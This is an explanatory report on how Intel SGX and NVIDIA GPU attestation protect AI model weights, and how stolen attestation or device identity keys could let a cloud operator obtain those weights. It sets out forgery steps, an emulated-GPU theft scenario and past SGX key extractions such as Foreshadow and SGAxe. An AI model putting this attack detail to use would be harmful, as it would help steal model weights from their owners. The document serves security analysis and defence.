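# What stolen Intel SGX attestation keys imply for AI accelerators that protect model weights

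## How a chip proves its identity, and why model weights can depend on it

Attestation lets a computer chip prove to a distant party what it is and which software it runs. The chip signs a short statement with a secret key that only it should hold, and the recipient checks the signature against certificates from the chip's maker. Intel built attestation into its processors as part of Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature that shields a program from everything else on the computer. Researchers have extracted the secret keys from SGX processors several times and used them to sign statements about machines that had no such shield. NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs (graphics processors, which now do much of the computing for large AI models) attest themselves in a similar way, so the history of SGX bears on how far their attestations can be trusted.

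A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs in order to run the model. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies the files can use the model without having paid to train it. Encryption protects the files on disk and in transit but not during use, because the processor has to compute on the unencrypted numbers and whoever administers the machine can normally read its memory. Confidential computing is the industry's name for protecting data during use. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks its use for weights and other key components fourth in importance. OpenAI proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach a GPU that has proved its identity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents confidential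 computing as a way to secure both the company's weights and its users' data.

### Hardware that hides a program from its host

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a chip that hides code and data from the machine's operator and its other software. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists isolation and remote attestation as a TEE's two main properties. A remote customer needs both, because without attestation they have only the operator's word that the isolation exists. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) describes a separation of roles in which the cloud provider runs the chip, the processor vendor secures it, and the customer controls the data.

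SGX creates TEEs called enclaves, each of which holds a single program. Van Schaik, Seto and colleagues explain in *SoK* that SGX relies only on the processor and a few helper enclaves that Intel signs. It is designed to protect enclaves even if the operating system, the firmware that starts the machine, and the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones) are all malicious.

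Early TEEs such as SGX had little memory and needed purpose-built software, according to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*. Cloud providers now mostly offer confidential VMs. A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine inside a CPU's TEE, and it runs ordinary software with few changes. Intel's version is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

A large model also needs a GPU, which is a separate chip outside the CPU's protection. NVIDIA gave its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs a TEE of their own. Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues, writing for Intel and NVIDIA, point out that a customer must therefore verify two independent environments. Traffic between the CPU and GPU is encrypted, and the slowdown is now small. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured a throughput loss of about 1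 to 3% when a well-configured server answered users' requests.

TEEs defend against attackers who control software, such as a cloud administrator with full access to the hypervisor. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists physical attacks as out of scope, along with side-channel attacks, in which an attacker infers secrets from timing, memory traffic or other by-products of a computation. A cloud operator has physical access to the machine, so a model owner who distrusts the operator completely needs more protection than the makers promise.

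### Signatures, certificates and measurements

A digital signature uses a pair of mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly produce a new one. A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed exactly this message. It does not show where the private key was at the time or whether the message is true.

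The verifier, the party or program that checks an attestation, also needs to know who owns the public key it uses. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner, and certificates can form a chain. Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, the documentation for a data-analysis product, describes the chain for SGX. Intel's root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, and the intermediate key signs a certificate for a key in each processor. A verifier that stores only Intel's root public key can therefore check a processor it has no record of.

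The convenience comes from trusting the maker and therefore every device it has certified. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, a general description of attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues contrast this with a verifier that stores the keys of particular devices and so trusts only those devices. They consider this restriction important in many cases because physical possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible.

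Certificates identify the chip, but identifying the software requires a measurement, which is a cryptographic hash the chip computes of what it has loaded. A hash function turns any file into a short fixed-length value, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same value. An SGX measurement covers an enclave's initial code and data, and SGX separately records a hash of the key the developer used to sign the enclave. A confidential VM's measurement covers its state at launch but not programs that start later. *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a post by Confidential AI, a vendor of such systems, describes two programs in different containers on the same protected server that have identical attestations because both start after the launch. The company had to add its own mechanism to tell them apart.

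To produce an attestation, the chip collects the measurements, adds version numbers for its own firmware and a short field that software inside the TEE can fill with anything, and signs the whole with its attestation key. A program can put the hash of its own public key in that field, which ties the attestation to an encrypted connection. Without that tie, a verifier would know that a sound machine exists somewhere, but not whether its connection leads to that machine.

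### Releasing a weight key, step by step

Birkholz and colleagues list protecting machine-learning models among their standard uses for attestation. In this use, a service checks a device before it releases either the model or a key to decrypt it. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes such a procedure for its GPUs.

Suppose a model owner wants to run its model on the servers of a cloud operator it does not trust. The owner encrypts the weights and gives the operator the encrypted files and a disk image containing the operating system and the software that runs the model. The owner sends the decryption key to a key service, along with a policy that lists the acceptable measurements. The operator starts the image as a confidential VM on an Intel server with a confidential GPU attached, and the processor measures the image as it loads.

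The VM now requests the weight key. The verifier answers with a nonce, a random number it has never used before. Attestation schemes often use nonces to show that evidence is fresh, as IETF's *Nonce Extension for CMP/EST* (2024) notes. Otherwise, an attacker could record a good attestation and send it again later. Software inside the VM creates a new key pair for this exchange and obtains a CPU attestation whose free field covers the nonce and the new public key. The GPU signs a separate attestation of its firmware and configuration, also with a nonce. Both attestations go to the verifier, which can be an outside service. For example, the AI company Cohere uses Intel Trust Authority for its own product, according to its *Confidential Computing Primer*.

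The verifier checks the signatures up to Intel's and NVIDIA's root certificates, confirms that the nonce is present, compares the measurements with the policy, and checks both companies' lists of revoked certificates. If every check passes, the key service encrypts the weight key to the VM's new public key and sends it. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted link, so the operator only ever handles ciphertext.

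The operator already has the encrypted weights and needs only the weight key. If it also has an attestation key stolen from an Intel processor, it can use an ordinary program to write the CPU's attestation and sign it with that key, without starting a confidential VM.

| The verifier checks | On an honest machine | Why the false attestation passes |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and certificate chain | The attestation key signs inside the TEE | The stolen key produces the same valid signature, and the genuine certificates match it |
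| Nonce | The VM includes the fresh value | The forger includes it too, since it signs on demand |
| Measurements | The processor hashes what it loaded | The forger writes in the hash that the policy expects |
| Revocation and firmware version | The maker lists the chip as valid and up to date | The maker does not yet know of the theft, and the forger states the version that fits the stolen key |
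| Binding to the connection | The free field covers the VM's public key | The free field covers the forger's public key |
| GPU attestation | The attached GPU signs | The forger uses a stolen GPU key, or relays the answer of a genuine GPU elsewhere |

The operator has the disk image, so they can learn the expected measurement by reading it off one honest launch. The nonce stops only the replay of old attestations. The binding now helps the forger, because the key service encrypts the weight key so that only the forger can decrypt it.

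The last row is the only one where a stolen Intel key is not enough, because that key cannot sign for an NVIDIA GPU, which has its own device identity key and certificates. An attacker could instead relay the attestation of a genuine GPU, but this works only if the verifier has no proof that the CPU and GPU belong to the same machine.

### Intel's hierarchy of keys

The keys in an Intel processor are derived from two secrets that Intel burns into tiny fuses during manufacture. The first, the root provisioning key, is unique to each CPU, and Intel keeps a copy in order to issue certificates. The second, the root seal key, is random. Intel states that it removes all traces of this key from its own systems after burning it in, but outsiders cannot confirm the deletion.

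The processor derives further keys from these roots on request, and each key depends on which enclave requests it. The processor computes a sealing key from the chip's secret, the enclave's identity and the current security version numbers. The enclave can encrypt data with this key, store the ciphertext on an ordinary disk and recover the data after a restart. The early Intel paper *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* describes the aim as letting only the same enclave software unseal what it sealed. A developer can also choose a looser rule that lets all enclaves with the developer's signature share a sealing key on that chip.

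Attestation runs through two helper enclaves from Intel. The provisioning certification enclave derives the provisioning certification key (PCK) from the root provisioning key. The identity of Intel's signing key enters into the derivation, as the Fedora Project explains in its notes on packaging the software for Linux, so an enclave with anyone else's signature cannot compute the same result. Intel publishes a certificate for each PCK. The quoting enclave holds the attestation key and signs the finished attestations, which Intel calls quotes. The PCK connects the two by signing a statement that the attestation key originated in a genuine quoting enclave. Written from the top down, the chain runs:

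Intel's root key → intermediate key → PCK → attestation key → quote

Confidential VMs depend on the same chain. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) found that SGX and TDX attestation both rely on a single provisioning certification enclave, so a key leaked from an SGX component also undermines the attestation of a TDX virtual machine with a GPU attached.

The quoting enclave can regenerate its attestation key instead of storing it. According to Intel's programming reference, it runs its own sealing key through a fixed series of cryptographic functions to get 320 bits, then generates a 256-bit signing key from them. The same inputs give the same key after every restart. When Intel issues a security update, the version numbers change, and so do the attestation key and the PCK. Intel can therefore recover from a leak by certifying the new keys and marking the old version as out of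 date. Intel's checking software treats a revoked key as a final failure, but it reports an out-of-date machine as a case for further analysis, and a verifier may decide to accept it.

Much of the published work on SGX concerns an older scheme, Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), which Intel has discontinued, according to Intel's *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*. Under EPID, each processor obtained its attestation key from Intel over the network. The provisioning enclave, another of Intel's helper enclaves, received the key and encrypted it for storage, and the quoting enclave decrypted it to sign. EPID used group signatures, so a verifier could confirm that a genuine Intel processor had signed without learning which one.

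### What a thief gains from each key

A stolen sealing key decrypts data that one enclave, or one developer's enclaves, sealed on one processor at one security version. The thief also needs the sealed files. If a server had received a model's weight key and sealed it to disk, the thief would get that model. The stolen key can't decrypt files sealed on other processors, because their keys come from different fuses. The theft affects other machines only if the files contain a secret that many machines share.

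With a stolen attestation key, a thief can sign attestations and so obtain secrets that the original processor never had, even though the key itself decrypts nothing. Van Schaik and colleagues wrote an emulator that uses leaked attestation keys to run SGX enclaves outside SGX, on nearly any hardware, including AMD, ARM and Apple processors. The emulator looks like a genuine Intel enclave to the remote party, but the person running it can read all of the enclave's memory. Under the weight-release procedure above, the thief could request weights from every model owner whose verifier accepts the original processor's certificate.

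The PCK is one level above the attestation key. Someone who steals it can create new attestation keys at will and certify them without a quoting enclave, as Chuang and colleagues did. Theft of the root provisioning key would be even worse, because the thief could in principle also compute the PCK for later security versions, so an update would no longer restore trust in that chip.

The quoting enclave's sealing keys protect the chip's identity as well as stored data, because they give access to the attestation key. Under EPID, the enclave used a sealing key to decrypt the stored attestation key, whereas in the current scheme it computes the attestation key from a sealing key. An attacker who can read sealing keys out of arbitrary enclaves will therefore target the quoting enclave and gain the ability to impersonate the chip.

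Cloud operators have also come to rely less on sealing and more on attestation. Servers in a large cluster start and stop constantly, and one processor cannot decrypt a file that another has sealed. Confidential AI gives this need for long-lived secrets shared between machines as its reason for releasing keys after attestation. Each new server must pass attestation before it receives the key, so the owner's protection depends on every check. A single mistaken release is enough to lose the weights, because revocation can stop the false machine from obtaining another key but cannot recover a file that the thief has already decrypted and copied.

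## The keys and certificates inside a confidential NVIDIA GPU

A service that releases a weight key to a server with a confidential GPU checks two attestations, and the GPU's attestation depends on keys and certificates from NVIDIA. No full public specification of them exists. Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the design in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). They tested an H100, the data-centre GPU of the Hopper generation, which preceded Blackwell. They modified the open-source part of NVIDIA's driver to record its traffic with the GPU, and filled the gaps from patents, talks and forum posts. They label some conclusions as speculation.

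### How the GPU starts up

Three small processors inside the GPU handle most of its security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that runs next. The GPU System Processor (GSP) initialises the rest of the GPU and sets up encrypted communication with the driver inside the confidential VM. The Secure Processor (SEC2) decrypts and checks commands and data from the VM, and wipes sensitive data from the GPU's memory.

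In the forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller*, an NVIDIA engineer said that a separate security chip starts first on boards that have one, followed by FSP, GSP and SEC2. FSP's firmware has to pass two checks, one by the separate chip and one by FSP's own boot ROM. A boot ROM is code fixed in the silicon at manufacture, so an attacker who rewrites the board's flash memory still can't replace the code that does the checking.

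Next, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the driver sends FSP the memory address of GSP's first firmware, along with a hash, a public key and a signature. FSP verifies the signature and starts that code, which then verifies and loads the rest of GSP's firmware. This firmware usually comes with the driver, as Gu and colleagues note, so NVIDIA can replace it in an ordinary driver release. The signature shows only that NVIDIA made the firmware, and old versions with known flaws have valid signatures too, so the GPU must also attest which version it is running.

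Sources differ on whether SEC2 can start GSP. The engineer put SEC2 after GSP in the startup order, and the Linux kernel documentation states that SEC2 has no part in starting GSP on either Hopper or Blackwell. These accounts are compatible, since SEC2 could start once GSP is running. But Gu and colleagues found driver code suggesting that on Blackwell, SEC2 can start GSP in place of FSP. NVIDIA has not clarified this, and when a developer asked about SEC2 and the GPU's copy engines in *About CE and SEC2*, the company replied that it does not document them further.

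### What is fused and what is derived

The GPU has one key burned into its silicon and computes another when it starts. Neither is held in firmware. NVIDIA distributes the same firmware to all its customers, so a key stored there would be identical on every GPU.

The device identity key is an elliptic-curve private key that is different in every H100, according to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney, 2023). NVIDIA burns the key into fuses, keeps the matching public key, and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacture. This implies that the key exists outside the chip for a while, so customers have to trust NVIDIA to destroy those copies, as they have to trust Intel with its root seal key. If NVIDIA does destroy them, someone who later broke into its records would find no device identity keys. A breach of Intel's records would be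 more dangerous in this respect, because Intel keeps each processor's root provisioning key.

The attestation key is the derived one. Gu and colleagues explain that the GPU mixes a fused secret with measurements of particular firmware to compute it:

attestation key = function of (fused secret, firmware measurements)

The GPU repeats this computation at every full reset and gets the same attestation key as long as the firmware hasn't changed. The device identity key then signs a certificate for that key.

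The scheme resembles an industry design called DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine. In Google's *Open Profile for DICE*, the chip uses its hardware secret in a single computation, just before the boot ROM starts the first replaceable software. That software receives the result but never the hardware secret. The result depends on the software's hash, so if an attacker changes the software, it receives a different result. A flaw in one firmware version can therefore leak that version's key without exposing the hardware secret.

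It is unclear whether NVIDIA keeps the device identity key away from replaceable firmware in the same way. In the patents that Gu and colleagues consulted, only SEC2 can access the key, and SEC2 produces the attestation report. According to an NVIDIA talk, however, FSP produces the report, and the NVIDIA engineer on the forum said that a separate attestation partition in GSP's software does the signing. Gu and colleagues also connect the device identity certificate with GSP's boot ROM, which fits the engineer's account better than the patents.

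They point out that the user sees the same procedure either way. But the difference could be large for an attacker. If only a boot ROM can use the device identity key, a bug in firmware loaded later exposes at most the attestation key. If replaceable firmware can read the device identity key, the same bug could expose the chip's permanent identity. The sources also don't specify whether the "fused secret" in the derivation is the device identity key or a separate secret.

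### Five certificates and 64 measurements

The attestation key is at the bottom of a chain of five certificates. From the top down, with the signed report at the end, the chain runs:

root → model → provisioner → device identity → attestation → report

NVIDIA's root key signs its own certificate, and trust in every other certificate in the chain depends on it. The provisioner signs the device identity certificate when NVIDIA manufactures the GPU, and the GPU issues the attestation certificate. A verifier reads the attestation and device identity certificates from the GPU and gets the other three from the driver. It replaces the driver's copy of the root certificate with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false root with a consistent chain beneath it. It also checks with an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

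If the certificate chain is valid, the verifier requests the report. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component or setting. It also contains a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a joint talk by NVIDIA and Microsoft, lists what the measurements cover. Some describe settings fixed in manufacture, such as whether the chip permits debugging. Others cover the firmware in the board's flash memory, the code that arrives with the driver, and the firewalls that the GPU sets up as it boots. The report also records whether confidential mode is on, which the verifier needs to know because the untrusted host chooses the mode before the GPU boots.

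NVIDIA publishes the expected values in reference files, one for the driver and one for the GPU's firmware. A separate certificate chain protects these files. Comparing a GPU's measurements with the expected values can reject healthy hardware. Hopper GPUs can repair a faulty memory channel, and NVIDIA warned that a repaired GPU might fail attestation under some older drivers because the repair changes its measured configuration.

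### Session keys and the path of the weights

The GPU and the confidential VM encrypt model weights with fresh keys that they agree on every time the driver starts, not with the device identity key or the attestation key. The driver and GSP perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange, which lets two parties compute a shared secret over a line that others can read. They then derive separate keys for each kind of traffic from this secret.

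Gu and colleagues counted the keys on an H100. GSP has six, SEC2 has six, and the copy engines, which move bulk data such as weights, have 32. The copy engines have so many because there are eight of them, each with separate keys for the two directions of transfer and for two classes of software. To load a model, the driver encrypts the weights inside the VM and puts the ciphertext in ordinary memory that the host can read. A copy engine then fetches the ciphertext and decrypts it into a protected region of GPU memory, which a firewall blocks the host from accessing.

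The GPU erases its session keys when it resets and, according to Nertney, will not start a second session without a reset. Stealing a device identity key should therefore not help anyone decrypt traffic they recorded earlier. That key proves who took part in an exchange but is not an input to the shared secret. The thief has to use the key in a new session while a model owner still trusts it.

Blackwell keeps this arrangement and adds more encryption. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a mode in which the CPU and GPU, if both support it, encrypt the link between them in hardware, so data no longer has to pass through shared memory. Blackwell also encrypts traffic between GPUs, whereas Hopper's eight-GPU mode encrypts only the GPUs' traffic with the CPU.

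### Which attacks NVIDIA says it covers

Both white papers list software attacks, attempts to roll back firmware or data, replayed messages, cryptographic attacks and "basic physical attacks" as threats the GPU should withstand. NVIDIA's example of a basic physical attack is an interposer, a device inserted into a connection to record what passes through it. "Sophisticated physical attacks" are out of scope, and so is denial of service, because an operator can always cut the power. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* puts physical attacks out of scope without distinguishing basic from sophisticated ones.

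The white papers don't define "sophisticated". Gu and colleagues place the boundary at the chip package. The design assumes that an attacker may tap the link between CPU and GPU, rewrite the board's firmware or move the GPU to another VM, but won't open the package and probe the connections inside. The GPU's main memory is inside that package, and NVIDIA leaves it unencrypted, so the weights are in plaintext while the model runs. Someone who read that memory directly would not need a key.

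NVIDIA also aims to protect against interposers on the CPU's memory. The GPU can't provide this protection, because the confidential VM's data is in the server's ordinary memory chips. Nertney leaves encrypting that data to the CPU makers, so customers depend on Intel or AMD for this protection.

Reading a key out of the fuses with laboratory equipment would presumably count as a sophisticated physical attack, which NVIDIA does not promise to prevent. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list NVIDIA's countermeasures against fault injection, in which an attacker briefly disturbs a chip, for example through its power supply, to cause an error the attacker can exploit. NVIDIA says it introduced these countermeasures in the two GPU generations before Hopper. Neither source gives test results or estimates what an attack would cost, and attackers have extracted secrets from other NVIDIA chips.

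Gu and colleagues found weaknesses and reported them to NVIDIA. The driver and GSP encrypt the commands they exchange but not the headers, so a malicious host can watch when commands arrive and possibly reorder or repeat them. The time a transfer takes can reveal its size. The firewall hides almost all of the GPU's control registers from the host, but 1,042 register fields still returned values, and NVIDIA has not documented what they do. None of these weaknesses exposes a device identity key or an attestation key.

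### What a thief could do with each key

The white papers don't discuss what would happen if particular keys were stolen. The following table is an inference from the certificate chain, and it assumes in each case that a thief already has the key.

| Stolen key | Whom the thief can impersonate | Which measurements they can report | Would a firmware update help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation key | One GPU | Any, unless its certificate fixes the firmware hash | Only if the verifier can recognise and refuse the old key |
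| Device identity key | One GPU, at any firmware version | Any | No |
| Provisioner certificate key | Any number of invented GPUs under that provisioner | Any | No |
| Model certificate key | Any number of invented GPUs under that model certificate | Any | No |
| Root key | Any device that verifiers check against that root | Any | No, every verifier needs a new root |
| Firmware-signing key | None directly, but the thief can alter the firmware of genuine GPUs | The altered firmware's true hash, or false values if the signing code is altered too | Possibly, if the chip can stop accepting the stolen key |

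A thief who has the attestation key can sign a report containing NVIDIA's published reference values, just as someone with a stolen Intel key can forge a processor's measurements.

NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network processor rather than an AI accelerator, limits this kind of forgery. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a chain of six certificates. NVIDIA installs the fourth in write-protected memory during production, and the chip generates the fifth and sixth at each boot. The fifth contains a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware, and the sixth contains a hash of the firmware that runs afterwards. The key for the sixth certificate signs the measurements. If that key leaks, the thief can sign false measurements but can't change the hash in the certificate, so a verifier that compares the measurements with the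 hash can limit the thief to claiming the firmware version whose key leaked.

Gu and colleagues mention the attestation key in the GPU's attestation certificate but no firmware hash, so their account doesn't settle whether a GPU verifier could make this comparison. The answer determines how well a firmware update protects against a stolen attestation key. An update that changes the measured firmware gives the real GPU a new attestation key, but the thief still has the old key and a certificate validly signed by the device identity key. If that certificate contains the old firmware's hash, the verifier can refuse it. Without the hash, the thief can report the new firmware's measurements under the old key and appear up to date.

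#### The device identity key

With the device identity key, the thief doesn't need the GPU's own attestation key. They can generate a new key pair on any computer and sign an attestation certificate for it. They don't have to know how the GPU derives its real attestation key, because the verifier can't repeat that derivation. It only checks that the public key has a valid signature from a device that NVIDIA certified. If the certificate should contain a firmware hash, the thief can fill in the one the verifier expects.

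Firmware updates can't replace a stolen NVIDIA device identity key, because they don't change the fuses that hold it, so the key lasts as long as the chip. Intel's PCK does the same job but changes with security updates. Stealing NVIDIA's key is therefore more like stealing Intel's root provisioning key than stealing a PCK.

The damage is still limited to one identity, because every fake GPU made with the key has to present the same device identity certificate. NVIDIA could revoke that certificate without affecting any other GPU.

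#### The certificate authorities above it

A thief with the provisioner's key could issue certificates for nonexistent GPUs. Blocking these one at a time wouldn't stop the thief, who could make more. NVIDIA would have to revoke the provisioner's certificate, which would also make every genuine GPU certified under it fail attestation.

The number of GPUs that one provisioner covers is not public, but NVIDIA has documented the equivalent arrangement for its switch trays, which connect GPUs within a rack. Below the root, a second-level authority operates at headquarters, and each factory has several third-level authorities that certify devices directly. NVIDIA's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page lists at least two third-level certificates for one model of tray. If GPU production works the same way, each provisioner key certifies only part of the output. A provisioner key is probably also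 easier to steal than the keys above it, because a production line has to use it constantly, while a root key can stay offline for most of the year.

Switch trays differ from the GPU at the bottom of the chain. Their attestation key is inside a TPM, a standard security chip from another manufacturer. That manufacturer certifies a separate key that proves the TPM is genuine. To copy a tray's identity, a thief would therefore have to attack the TPM rather than NVIDIA's own silicon, which is the target on the GPU.

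A thief with the model certificate's key could certify new provisioners as well as new GPUs. The certificate's name suggests that it covers a single GPU model, but the sources don't confirm this. A thief with the root key could issue false certificates for every device under that root. No higher authority could revoke the root certificate, and each verifier stores its own copy, so every copy would have to be replaced.

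Recovering from these thefts would be extremely disruptive but possible in principle. NVIDIA has the public keys of its genuine GPUs and could certify them again under a new authority without changing the fuses. Nertney mentions an existing service that lets customers fetch a GPU's identity certificate using the chip's identifier. Recertification would not help a GPU whose own device identity key has leaked, because the thief's copy of the key would also match the new certificate.

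#### The firmware-signing key

The firmware-signing key is not part of the attestation chain. A thief who had this key and controlled the machine could make a genuine GPU accept altered firmware. The GPU would still measure that firmware. As the NVIDIA engineer explained on the forum, the measurements go into dedicated hardware registers that software can only extend. If the code that signs the measurements were unaltered, it would report an unfamiliar hash, and the verifier would reject the GPU.

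The thief would do better to alter the signing code. If this code runs on GSP, as the engineer wrote, altered GSP firmware could ignore the registers and sign the reference values. The GPU would derive a different attestation key for the altered firmware, but the device identity key would certify that key too. A verifier could then detect the fraud only from a firmware hash in the certificate. A thief who also had the key for NVIDIA's reference files could avoid detection by publishing the altered firmware's true hash as an expected value.

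An update would help only if GPUs can stop accepting the stolen key. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list firmware revocation among Hopper's features, but retiring an old firmware version is easier than retiring the key used to sign it. The driver supplies a public key along with GSP's firmware, so FSP must have a fixed reference for distinguishing NVIDIA's key from an attacker's. The Linux kernel documentation doesn't give the location of that reference. If it is in the boot ROM and allows only one key, NVIDIA could not replace that key on GPUs it has already sold.

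### An emulated GPU that receives real weights

Suppose a cloud operator has copied the device identity key of one H100. A model owner wants to run its model on one of the operator's servers, which has a genuine Intel processor with current firmware. The operator has no stolen Intel key and can't read the confidential VM's memory.

The operator controls which devices the VM sees. In the reference configuration in NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the host assigns a GPU to the VM through a setting in the program that runs the VM. To carry out the theft, the operator instead attaches an emulator, a program that responds to the driver as an H100 would.

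1. The driver in the VM starts a Diffie–Hellman exchange with what it takes to be GSP. The emulator completes the exchange and derives the same session keys as the driver.
2. The emulator generates an attestation key, certifies it with the stolen device identity key, and presents it with the H100's genuine device identity certificate.
3. The verifier sends a nonce. The emulator returns a report with that nonce and the expected values in the measurement records.
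4. The certificates lead to NVIDIA's root, the measurements match the reference files, and NVIDIA hasn't revoked the H100. The processor's attestation is genuine, so it passes too.
5. The key service sends the weight key to the VM. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the driver encrypts them again with the session keys and sends them to the emulator.
6. The emulator decrypts the weights, and the operator saves them.

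Every component on the CPU side has worked correctly. The VM runs the software the owner approved, and that software delivers the weights to the operator when it loads them onto the emulated GPU. NVIDIA recommends testing that a key service refuses a GPU whose confidential mode is off. The emulator would pass that check because it writes the mode into the report itself.

The sources establish the order of the messages, the structure of the certificates and the use of session keys for the transfer, but not how hard it would be to write a convincing emulator. The driver requires a great deal from a GPU before it will load a model. Gu and colleagues extracted 1,588 types of command from NVIDIA's development kit, although starting a GPU once would use only some of them. An operator might avoid part of the work by forwarding commands to a real GPU outside confidential mode and relaying its answers.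 On Blackwell, emulation would be harder if the VM required hardware encryption of the link, because the operator would need equipment that can take part in that protocol. Equipment with a valid identity key would presumably still be accepted.

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe VMs with up to eight GPUs. A model that needs all eight divides its weights among them, so one emulated GPU would receive only its own share. Eight emulators with the same stolen key would all present the same certificate, which a verifier could easily notice by comparing them. But the operator could put one emulator among seven real GPUs and restart the job repeatedly, moving the emulator to a different position each time to collect another share. The owner would see several restarts, each followed by a valid attestation.

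Nothing in the GPU's report ties the GPU to a particular machine, so the operator can use the key on any server, even if the H100 that supplied it is elsewhere or broken. The key works against any model owner whose verifier accepts that GPU. This can continue until NVIDIA revokes the certificate, which requires someone to discover the theft.

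## SGX keys extracted by software, and machines that stayed trusted afterwards

Between 2018 and 2022, several research teams used software alone to extract SGX attestation keys from Intel's quoting enclave. Intel released fixes, but vulnerable machines could keep passing attestation for months after a flaw became public. In 2022, one commercial service still accepted machines with a flaw that had been public for four years.

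### Foreshadow: reading an enclave through the cache

Processors save time through speculative execution, which means starting instructions before the processor has determined whether they should run. If they should not have run, the processor discards their results, but they still leave traces in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. A program can find these traces by timing its own reads, because cached data arrives sooner.

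Meltdown, an attack that became public in January 2018, used such traces to read the operating system's memory. It didn't work on SGX because a program that tries to read an enclave from outside gets a fixed dummy value rather than an error, so its speculative instructions have nothing secret to work with. *Breaking Virtual Memory Protection and the SGX Ecosystem with Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a way past this protection. The processor substitutes the dummy value only after checking that the memory page is present, and the operating system keeps the records for that check. An attacker who controls the operating system can mark the page as absent, so that the check fails before the substitution happens. The processor then briefly continues with whatever its innermost cache holds for that address. SGX encrypts enclave data in main memory but not in the cache,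 so the speculative instructions receive plaintext and can leave a trace that depends on it.

Foreshadow works even when the enclave isn't running. SGX relies on the operating system to move enclave pages in and out of its limited protected memory, and reloading a page puts its plaintext in the cache. The attack also works when the enclave's code has no mistakes, so enclave developers could not prevent it. Earlier speculative attacks on SGX depended on vulnerable instruction sequences in the victim's program, which a careful developer could remove.

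Intel's own enclaves were equally exposed. The team extracted the sealing key that protected the attestation key on disk, decrypted the attestation key, and signed false attestations with it. Intel's attestation service, which checked signatures on behalf of verifiers, accepted them. The attack runs:

readable enclave memory → sealing key → attestation key → forged attestation

Foreshadow itself can only read an enclave's memory, but the stolen keys also let an attacker falsify data. The sealing key lets them alter an enclave's stored data and re-encrypt it, and the enclave cannot detect the change. The attestation key lets them invent the results of a computation that no enclave performed.

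Two teams found the flaw independently, according to the project's website, *Foreshadow* (Van Bulck, Minkin and colleagues, 2018). One told Intel on 3 January 2018 and the other on 23 January, and the public learned of it that August. Intel confirmed that the flaw affected all Core processors with SGX from the Skylake and Kaby Lake generations. While investigating, Intel also found related flaws that could let one virtual machine read another's data. The researchers thought a victim would be unlikely to notice an attack, because it leaves no traces in typical logs and an attacker with full control of the machine can edit the logs.

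### SGAxe: a forged attestation from a fully updated machine

Intel responded to Foreshadow and similar attacks with new processor designs and new microcode, the low-level code inside a processor that its maker can update. The microcode overwrites caches and internal buffers to remove secrets that an attacker could read. *SGAxe* (van Schaik, Kwong and colleagues, 2020) showed that these measures still didn't protect the attestation key.

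They built on CacheOut, an earlier attack that exploited the order in which the processor clears its memory. When the cache is full, the processor moves older data out through one of the buffers that Intel's microcode overwrites. After the overwriting, an attacker can fill the cache with their own data, which pushes the secret back into the buffer, and then sample it.

The test machine had the latest microcode and a Core i9-9900K, a processor with hardware fixes for Meltdown and Foreshadow. Intel's attestation service rated the machine as trusted. The researchers had to turn on a processor feature that operating systems disable by default on this model, but SGX's threat model allows this because it assumes that the attacker controls the operating system.

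Intel's code erases the sealing key from memory immediately after use, so the researchers had to catch it during a short interval. They used the operating system's control over memory to pause the quoting enclave in that interval and never resumed it, so no defence in the enclave's code could take effect. Over five attempts, they correctly read an average of 84% of the bytes they wanted. These bytes came from the series of round keys that AES, a standard cipher, derives from the sealing key. Because AES computes each round key from the one before, the researchers could find and correct the errors within seconds on an ordinary laptop.

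They used the sealing key to decrypt the attestation key, then signed a fake attestation with it. They replaced the enclave's measurement with "This enclave should not be trusted" and filled the free field with the opening of "Mary had a little lamb". Intel's service returned "OK" because the signature was valid and Intel had not revoked the key.

The team also used the stolen key on a second computer, which had been failing attestation because of a flaw in its graphics unit. With the key, the computer passed because its attestations appeared to come from the first machine.

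Van Schaik and colleagues told Intel about CacheOut in October 2019. Initial results became public on 27 January 2020, a date both sides had agreed on, but Intel planned its microcode fix for 9 June. The flaw was therefore public for more than four months while even fully updated machines were vulnerable.

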